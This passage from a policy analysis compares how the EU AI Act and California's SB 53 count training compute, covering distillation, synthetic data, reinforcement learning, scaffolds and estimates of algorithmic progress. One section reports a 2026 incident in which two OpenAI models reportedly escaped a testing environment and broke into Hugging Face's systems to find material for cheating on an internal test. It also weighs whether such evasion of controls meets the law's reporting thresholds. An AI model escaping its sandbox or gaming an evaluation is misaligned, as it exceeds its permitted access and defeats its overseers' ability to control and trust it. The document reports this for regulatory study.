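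If a developer trains on synthetic text that isn't public, it must count the compute used to generate that text and any text it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. If the synthetic text is publicly available, nobody has to count the compute used to generate it, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

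A developer who distills a model doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model, but does have to count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training text. This exemption confirms much of what Harned suspected in 2024.

Suppose a teacher has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. None of that counts toward the student. The teacher then writes 5 trillion tokens of training text, at two operations per parameter per token:

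2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24

Training a student with 50 billion parameters on this text takes another 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 5.5 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. But if the developer has the teacher write 15 trillion tokens and keeps only the best third, the writing alone takes 1.2 × 10^25, which puts the student over the threshold. So the rule penalizes the careful selection that makes synthetic text useful, at least when the teacher is large.

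The guidelines may create a second obstacle, because they treat a model as on the EU market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A teacher model that exists only to produce a student model for European customers might fit this description, and the full duties would then apply to it. The Commission doesn't discuss that case and may not have had distillation in mind.

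Reinforcement learning counts, since it updates the model's parameters. The attempts that the model generates along the way probably count too, as private synthetic data. Training a separate reward model to grade the attempts doesn't count. (Running the reward model is a different matter. The exemption covers only its training, so the general rule would seem to bring the grading back in.)

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pretraining run and treats everything the same provider does to it afterwards as work on the same model, so a developer can't restart the count by calling each stage a new model. For example, a model pretrained with 8 × 10^24 operations and given another 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning two years later has crossed the 10^25 threshold, and its provider must notify the Commission.

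A developer that merges or averages the weights of several models (the trained values of their parameters) must add up the compute behind all of them. The guidelines contain no rule for averaging the models' answers, which is what Hooker asked about, or for a chain of models that pass work to one another.

Research is the largest exclusion from the compute count. Developers don't have to count experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as trial runs that lead to a more efficient training method. A lab could use 5 × 10^25 operations to develop a training method and 8 × 10^24 to train a model with it, and only the second figure would count. This seems sensible for ordinary research, because otherwise all of a lab's past experiments would count toward each new model. The exclusion is harder to apply to an automated search that tries thousands of designs and keeps the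 best one, since no human has to learn anything from it, so that compute might count under the general rule.

These compute estimates are not very precise, because providers may use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. A provider could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 when the true total is 1.1 × 10^25.

### When a different company modifies the model

Much of the industry builds on models that someone else trained, and the AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's proposed **one-third rule**, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

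A third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1 405B and 1.1 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for the rest. A company that exceeds the applicable figure when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

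The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today and calls the rule forward-looking. It expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, but much smaller ones can do so too. OpenAI's o1 is probably an example, since Epoch AI estimated that its extra training used less than a tenth of the original compute. If an outside company had done the same to somebody else's model, the modification would have been far below the one-third threshold.

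That company might still be a provider, because the Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third threshold is only an indicator. A regulator could reasonably say that o1 met the test, but a company that relied on the threshold would have had no warning that it might count as a provider.

The one-third rule also fits awkwardly with the cumulative count. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. But the first company never trained anything above the threshold, and the second isn't a provider under the indicator because it used less than a third of the original compute. The problem is greater with merging, because averaging the weights of other people's models takes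 almost no compute. The guidelines add up the compute behind a merged model but don't make clear who is responsible for the total.

### Designation below the line

Gaps like these matter less because the Commission can also place a model below the 10^25 threshold in the heavier European tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it should consider factors including the model's size, training data and compute, its results on capability tests, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many businesses and people use it.

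Tools and autonomy are the most relevant items for agent systems. They let the Commission consider what a model can do inside a scaffold, even though the scaffold adds nothing to the model's training compute. But the Commission still designates individual models, and it's unclear what it would do about a group of models that are each unremarkable.

The Commission's power to designate models is also limited because it compares a model with the most advanced ones of the day, so the standard rises as those improve. The power suits a small model that catches up with the frontier, but is poorly suited to one that reaches some fixed dangerous level after the frontier has moved well beyond it. The Commission could try to designate that model for its impact instead, if enough people used it.

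(The same moving standard helps providers above 10^25 that contest their classification, because the best models may have left theirs behind. The Commission will consider how far above the threshold the model is, but it won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe.)

For models below the threshold, the duties begin only when the Commission tells the provider of its decision. Officials first have to notice the model, which may be the weak point. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) complains that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including the ones about compute.

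An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have given the Attorney General a comparable power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments replaced this power with the yearly recommendations to the legislature and removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

### California's shorter rule

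The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." Its only rule for counting them is that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

The statute clearly covers a model that gets much of its ability from reinforcement learning. It has no provision on synthetic text, distillation, reward models or merging. Since it lists what the compute total "shall include", a court could decide that other things count too, but a developer reading the text today would have to guess.

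California's rule for companies that modify other people's models is simpler than Europe's. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, which most naturally means the developer's own compute. On that reading, a company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^24 is not a frontier developer, however much the fine-tuning changes the model.

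The statute might cover groups of models because it defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Most engineers would call that a system rather than a model. Read literally, the definition could treat a dozen cooperating models as one. A court would probably have to decide whether they would also count as a single foundation model, "trained on a broad data set".

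The law's whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the law. It protects certain safety staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's *foundation* models, whether or not the model passed 10^26. One of these employees who found that a small distilled model posed such a risk could report it with legal protection, even though the company owed the public no transparency report on that model. The protection applies only if another model has already made the company a frontier developer.

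The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one. That clause probably didn't survive the amendments of March 2026, which gave New York the same trigger as California, because California's definition has no such clause.

### Six systems under the two laws

The table applies both laws to six hypothetical systems, each built by a single company. "Covered" means subject to the heavier European duties for systemic risk or to California's duties for frontier models. Section numbers beginning with 22757 are from SB 53. European references are to the Commission's guidelines, except those marked as articles of the Act.

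| System | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A student model with 1.5 × 10^24 operations of training, distilled from a teacher of 1.2 × 10^26 that wrote 5 trillion tokens for it | Not covered: Annex A.1 leaves out the teacher's training, and the total is 5.5 × 10^24 | Not covered: 22757.11(i) counts the model's own training |
| A model with 6 × 10^25 of pretraining and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Covered: Article 51(2), on pretraining alone | Covered: 22757.11(i)(2) adds the two stages |
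| Ten cooperating models of 9 × 10^24 each | Unclear: Article 51(2) refers to the training of one model, and Annex A.1 has no rule for a group | Not covered: 22757.11(i)(1), since even the sum is below 10^26 |
| A scaffold around a covered model of 2 × 10^26 | Covered: Section 3.1.3 keeps the model's duties in place inside a larger system | Covered: 22757.11(i)(1), since the model inside is unchanged |
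| A neuro-symbolic prover that took 2 × 10^26 to train and does only mathematics | Not covered: Article 3(63) requires generality | Not covered: 22757.11(f) requires generality |
| A merger of two models of 6 × 10^25 each | Covered: Annex A.1 adds them, and each is above 10^25 anyway | Unclear: 22757.11(i)(2) has no rule for adding two original runs |

The case of the ten cooperating models matters most to the argument about redirection. In Europe, the company would most naturally count each model separately, because the Act refers to a model and "its" training. If the Commission added them together, the group would be at nine times the threshold. A company that trained the models on one another's private outputs would also have to count the compute used to produce those outputs, which could put some of the models over the threshold individually. In California, the group falls below the threshold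 on any reading, but a group of twelve would total 1.08 × 10^26, and the statute's unusual definition of a model could then affect whether the group is covered.

The company that trained a model keeps its legal duties when another company writes the scaffold, and a company that only writes this surrounding software generally doesn't acquire them. The EU has one exception. If the model's developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU and another company sells a product built on the model there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. In California, harm from a frontier model combined with other software counts toward catastrophic risk if the model "materially" contributed to it. But a better scaffold could make a model much more dangerous without requiring a new transparency report, because the law requires one only for a new or "substantially modified" model. The law leaves large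 developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial.

Whether the laws cover a neuro-symbolic prover depends on how its neural network was trained. Such a prover joins a network that proposes steps in a proof to a program that checks them by formal rules. If the developer trained the network from scratch on mathematics, the system is narrow and neither law covers it, however much compute the training used. If the developer instead specialised its own general-purpose language model, the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle suggests that the prover is still the same model and that the developer has the same duties. Coverage under California's law is less certain, because someone would have to decide whether a specialised version is still "designed for generality".

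The checker works mostly with logic and whole numbers. The European threshold counts only floating-point operations, while California's also counts integer operations, so heavy use of a checker during training could add to the Californian total but not the European one. The difference is probably small compared with the computation used to train the network.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a secure testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal test (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). California had the country's first law on reporting serious incidents with frontier models, but the state said the incident did not meet the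 law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

"Threshold" here could refer to a model's compute or an incident's severity. California requires incident reports only for frontier models, so developers don't have to report an incident with a model at or below 10^26 operations, whatever the harm. The law encourages them to report those incidents voluntarily. It also sets a high bar for what counts as a "critical safety incident", which an incident can meet in four ways.

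Two of them require death or bodily injury, either from someone gaining access to a model's weights or from a loss of control over the model. A third requires that a catastrophic risk came about, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight under catastrophic risk, so the Hugging Face break-in involved the right kind of conduct, but it was far too small to meet the third requirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes no deaths, injuries or damage near that scale.

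The remaining route requires no injury. It applies when a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This route fits the incident most closely, but whether it applies is debatable. Escaping a test environment gets around the developer's controls, but it isn't necessarily deception, and a regulator would still have to find that the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

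The harm definition alone is enough to explain the result. The compute threshold can't be ruled out as an additional reason, because OpenAI doesn't usually publish how much compute its models take to train. But there is no sign that the threshold was the deciding reason, or that OpenAI designed the models to stay below it. The law can also cover unreleased models, since the state's reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The case is good evidence that a large developer's serious incident can fall outside SB 53, but it only weakly supports the idea that compute thresholds let unusual architectures escape regulation.

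Although the break-in fell outside the reporting duty, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to it, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Uuk reports that the European Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The AI Act lets the Commission request information from providers without first showing that anyone was hurt.

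### What California's review found

California next reviewed its law in a report that the Government Operations Agency released on November 18, 2026, after consulting outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's recommendations, two of which bear on scope. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and require companies to report a wider range of safety incidents.

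Wider reporting responds directly to the Hugging Face problem. The recommendation about baseline standards could be a much bigger change. If "all" is meant literally, the standards would apply to developers at any level of compute, so a company could no longer avoid them by staying below 10^26. But the governor's summary doesn't mention the compute threshold, and elsewhere it describes the proposals as oversight of "powerful AI models", so it would be rash to conclude that the state wants to drop the threshold.

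These are recommendations, and SB 53's definitions stay the same until the legislature changes them. The Department of Technology reviews those definitions separately each year.

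## How much capability can be trained below the line

A compute threshold is fixed, but developers keep learning to get the same capability from fewer operations. The speed of that change determines how long the threshold covers the models legislators meant it to cover, and affects how much capability a developer gives up by staying below it.

### Effective compute

A model can improve because its developer used more operations or because the developer used better methods. Researchers combine the two in one quantity, **effective compute**:

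effective compute = physical compute × efficiency factor

Physical compute is the number of operations in training, which is what the laws count. The efficiency factor compares what a developer gets from each operation now with what developers got in some starting year. Suppose the factor grows g-fold every year. A capability that took F operations at the start then takes F / g^t operations after t years, and the required compute has fallen tenfold once g^t = 10. Solving for t gives

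t = ln 10 / ln g

If g is 3, this comes to 2.303 / 1.099 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months. If g is 6, it is about 15 months.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European one, and the same formula gives the time it takes for the compute a capability needs to fall from one to the other. If a model needed 10^26 operations in January 2026, when California's law took effect, a developer could match it with 10^25 operations by about February 2028 at g = 3, and by about April 2027 at g = 6. A capability that needs 2 × 10^26 operations today will need only 10^26, the American threshold, within eight months at g = 3 and within five at g = 6.

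The European threshold is older. Two and a half years after the EU adopted it, a capability that took 10^25 operations in mid-2024 would take about 6 × 10^23 if g is 3, and about 1.1 × 10^23 if g is 6. The second figure is just above the lower European line, where the light duties begin.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year, on top of roughly threefold annual growth in efficiency. Together these cut the cost of a fixed capability by a factor of nearly four each year. Because the line is set in operations, not dollars, cheaper chips don't move a capability below it, but they let more organisations afford the capability once it is there.

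### Estimates of the yearly gain

Nobody can observe g directly. Researchers infer it by comparing models from different years, and their answers differ a lot.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an analysis of hundreds of language models released from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months, equivalent to a 2.83-fold reduction each year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the sources of that gain and could account for about 2.1-fold a year. They think better training data or many small improvements might explain the rest.

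Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at sixfold. (Google DeepMind paid for this work, and some of its staff took part.) They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, and fitted one scale to all of them. Each model has a capability on this scale and each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Models that never took the same tests can then be compared. The next step relates capability to compute:

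capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute without changing its methods, and b is the quality of those methods. To measure k, Ho and colleagues needed models of several sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

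The estimate of k is based on only a dozen models from one company, and the result is very sensitive to it. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1 to 50 times. A gain of 1 would mean that methods aren't improving, so capabilities that need compute above the line would never become trainable below it. With a fiftyfold gain, the required compute would fall tenfold in seven months.

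*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a still higher estimate. It measures how quickly later models match a capability that someone has already reached. A critic replied that the result is driven by a few wasteful models, including Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Comparisons with that model do imply very fast progress. Epoch AI gives it a score of 127.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 136.5, although its pretraining took less than a tenth as much compute. The two models were released eight months apart, so the implied gain is nearly fortyfold a year.

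The critic is probably right that this rate won't last, since it partly reflects how much compute was wasted on the earlier model. But the comparison still matters to regulators, because if Llama 3.1 405B was trained with ten times more compute than it needed, developers could already have matched its capabilities while staying below the European line when Meta released it.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall |
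| --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach and colleagues, reconstruction from parts | 2.1× | 37 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.83× | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the most efficient methods | 9× | 13 months |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 family only | 20× | 9 months |
| *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* | 60× | 7 months |

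The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six, which covers the better-supported estimates. But these estimates all describe past progress, mostly in pretraining. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* listed the rate of progress in the later training stages as an open problem.

Progress in pretraining may have sped up too. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own code, so the trend may look different on other text. A falling loss alone also doesn't show whether OpenAI used better methods or just more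 compute. If better methods explain much of the faster fall, the estimates in the table are too low for 2026.

### What a smaller run gives up

These calculations assume that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Ho and colleagues state this assumption and say they lack the data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it and found that it fails for the improvements that mattered most.

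One study trained small transformers with and without recent refinements, and compared them with LSTMs, an older type of network. Most of the refinements improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefit didn't grow with the size of the run. By contrast, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

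These results imply a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM when extended to about 10^22 operations, where Gundlach and colleagues put the trend for notable models in 2023. Measured on a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the transformer itself and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more in larger runs. For a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about twentyfold.

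The leading developers were increasing their compute throughout the period, so part of what looks like a yearly improvement in methods was the growing advantage that transformers gain from larger runs. A developer that holds its compute fixed to stay under a legal line doesn't get that part, so its models will improve more slowly than the industry trend suggests. The compute needed for a given capability will take longer than 15 or 25 months to fall from 10^26 to 10^25. The developer may also miss new methods, because an improvement that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

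However, Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and they didn't study reinforcement learning. A "small" run here also means one of about 10^16 operations, a billion times smaller than the European threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is very large by this standard and gets nearly all the benefit of the transformer. Their results therefore give good reason to doubt that tiny models will replace large ones, but little reason to think that a developer loses much by stopping just short of the line.

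Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough price for stopping short. The most capable models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale. A company that cuts a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 8.8 × 10^25 loses 0.168 × ln(1.25), or 0.04 points, which is less than a month of progress at that rate. A company that cuts from 10^26 to just under 10^25 loses 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 points, which is more than eight months. (With the lowest and highest values of k, that becomes six and ten months.)

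Heim and Koessler's claim that avoidance isn't worthwhile therefore depends on how far a developer has to move. Losing eight months is a serious handicap for a company that competes to have the best model, but losing less than a month is not, since an ordinary delay could easily take as long.

### Distillation and reinforcement learning

Two methods make a model more capable than one would expect from its own operation count. Both were widely used before the American state laws took effect.

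Distillation is efficient because a student model learns more from each token than it would from ordinary training text, so it needs fewer tokens. Ordinary text shows only which word came next. A teacher model can also supply its logits, the scores it gives to every possible next word, which show the student how plausible each alternative was.

Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from BERT in 2019, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. BERT was tiny by today's standards, so these results are weak evidence of how much performance a frontier model would lose. More recently, Meta distilled its mid-sized and small Llama 4 models from a larger one, Behemoth.

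Distillation doesn't save training compute if the teacher's training is counted. Training DistilBERT and its teacher took 103% of the compute needed to train the teacher alone, not including the compute used to run the teacher to produce the logits. Distillation is still useful because one teacher can train many students and each student takes less compute to run. But somebody has to train the teacher first, so a developer can use distillation to bring an existing capability below the line but can't easily use it to reach a new one there.

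The student's developer can usually get logits only from a model it owns or can download. A company that buys answers from a competitor's service gets finished text, which is less informative.

Reinforcement learning can improve a reasonably good pretrained model without a stronger one, provided it uses tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a well-documented case. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 10% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. After 8,000 training steps, it solved 71%. Epoch AI estimates that this took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of V3, so the total including pretraining was roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, well under half of the European threshold.

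The gain also shows up on broader measures than a mathematics contest, which suits the method unusually well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by pretraining loss, which doesn't change with reinforcement learning. According to the figures tabulated in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, but scored 127 and 149. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

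Epoch AI calculates that the best models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year on its similar index. At that rate, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three years. Some of the gain comes from having o3 generate more reasoning before it answers, which uses compute after training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which is also the ratio between the two thresholds.

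Developers can get a gain like that with little compute only once. The compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold every three to five months in the period Epoch AI studied. If it starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, one such increase makes it as large as pretraining. Both American and European rules count this compute, so further gains from reinforcement learning then move a model toward the line just as more pretraining would.

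Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are less sure that this will hold capability back. They think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. If they are right, a developer could start from a model it already has and add whatever training the threshold allows.

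### Anthropic's disclosure

Until recently, outsiders had to guess how much compute the leading American companies used. On December 4, 2026, in the same article, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that in many cases the models used "considerably less". In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov quotes a post by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who said the models included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". McCandlish also said that the compute totals include reinforcement learning.

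This is the best evidence so far that a developer can train a frontier model below the American line of 10^26 operations. Anthropic would owe California no transparency report for such a model, however capable it was. The European threshold of 10^25 may well cover the same models, because a run can use considerably less than 10^26 operations and still exceed it.

The quoted statements don't name the models. Nesov thinks they are consistent with Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 through 4.8 used less and that Opus 5.5 probably used more.

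Reinforcement learning counts, but it's also unclear from the statements whether Anthropic included the compute for generating synthetic text or running a teacher model. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a Mythos model. If so, a model below the line would have gotten some of its ability from one above it, and California's count would leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

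The statements also don't give the number format. Chips can multiply 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, with some loss of precision, and California's definition counts either as one operation. Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, up from twice as fast on older chips. So two companies could rent the same machines for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of four.

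The disclosure surprised people who follow this closely. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, three times the limit that most of the year's models stayed under. Regulators would also have difficulty checking a company's figure from public information.

Anthropic had enough compute for runs well above the line. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 1% of that. The disclosure doesn't explain why Anthropic usually kept its runs smaller, or whether the law played any part.

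Smaller runs do not seem to have been a response to SB 53. In March 2025, ten months before the law took effect, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Willison (2025). Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

### Whether the largest model is still the strongest

Developers above the line can use better methods too. Two companies using the same methods have the same efficiency factor, so the one with ten times the physical compute has ten times the effective compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. A company that stops at 10^26 operations while a competitor follows that trend will be behind by a factor of 5 after one year and 25 after two, whatever g is. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a factor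 of 25 is about equal to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Heim and Koessler rely on this argument when they predict that the most capable models will stay above the threshold. The argument holds only if companies use the same methods, and in early 2025 they didn't. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 that February after an unusually large pretraining run. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Epoch AI's index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month and trained with less than 10^26 operations, scored 142, as did o1, which was already two months old. Both models had reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 lacked. GPT-5 later beat GPT-4.5 as well, probably with less training compute.

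The evidence from 2026 fits the argument better. Mythos was a large jump over earlier Claude models, and several writers suspect that its size contributed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests an unusually large increase in training compute as a possible cause. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thinks Mythos is plausibly among the first models large enough to make full use of 10^27 operations. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, but considers more compute a likely factor too. Anthropic hasn't published Mythos's total training compute, so these explanations remain uncertain.

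If these guesses are right, Anthropic's strongest models are above the American line and most of its others are below it. A threshold would then still pick out the very best models, which is what Heim and Koessler want from a first filter. But McCandlish remarked that some of the smaller models had also pushed the frontier, so the filter would have missed models that were, for a time, among the best available.

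The gap may also close quickly. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods developed since then are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If he is right, a developer using the new methods could already match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold. Matching the newer Fable 5.2 would still take more.

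## Can scaffolds, longer thinking and groups of small models replace a larger training run

A developer that stays below a compute threshold can try to make up the difference after training. It can put software around the model, let the model reason for longer, or have several models work on the same question. None of this adds to a model's training compute, so if it worked well enough, a company could sell the abilities of a large model while training only small ones.

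These methods raise scores, sometimes by a lot. But larger models can use them too, and they add computing costs every time the system answers a question.

### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent scaffold is an ordinary program that calls the model many times and acts on what it writes. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that keeps crashing. A typical scaffold works roughly like this:

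1. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools, and the model writes a plan.
2. The model writes a command, such as one that opens a file or runs the program. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
3. The growing record of these steps is the agent's memory. When the record gets too long for the model to read, the model writes a summary and continues from that.
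4. The scaffold checks the repair by running the program's tests. If there are no tests, another copy of the model can review the work.
5. If the repair fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. The scaffold can also start several attempts from scratch and keep the best one.

The arrangement of these steps matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. Another has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out in a fresh session, and the last divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that decides when the task is finished. For Claude Opus 4.7, the best and worst scaffolds were 28 points apart on the harder questions, leaving out runs that failed because of a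 software fault. (The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, so part of the gap may come from the tools.)

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a 28-point gain on one test with a 5-point gain on another, or either of them with a larger training run. Researchers therefore convert such gains into training compute:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without the added method. If a model trained with 10^25 operations performs as well in a scaffold as a model trained with 5 × 10^25 does without one, the gain is 5.

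Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the first broad survey of these gains, using results that other researchers had published. Most of the methods they looked at were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning a model to use a method typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. The cost of running the model varied much more:

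| Method | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | Inference compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, mathematics, dates | More than 20 | About the same |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | Many tests | More than 9 | 10 times as much |
| An agent that searches through possible programs and learns from failed ones | Short programming problems | More than 10 | About 80 times |
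| A second model that picks the best of 100 solutions | Mathematical word problems | More than 26 | About 200 times |
| Generating 1,000 times as many candidate programs | Competitive programming | More than 100 | 1,000 times |

The programming agent in the third row shows what replacing a larger training run would look like. With this scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 with a basic prompt, although training GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute.

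Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as useful overall as five times more training would, because training improves many abilities at once. They also measured each gain at the model size the original researchers used, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains depend on scale. Most importantly for this question, many of the figures compare a small model that has the method with a large one that doesn't.

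Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a more recent estimate. It fits a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then uses the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much as it used. Across several tests and pairs of models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

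For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about half of the gain seems to come from reasoning training and half from longer thinking. The two gains multiply, so a tenfold total would mean about threefold from each. Only the gain from longer thinking is left out of the legal count, and it required the model to write 10 to 20 times as much text.

### Where larger budgets stop helping

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the effect of giving an agent far more inference compute than usual. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same simple scaffold, with large token budgets and up to 999 chances to submit an answer. In half of the runs, the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right.

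| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench: tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
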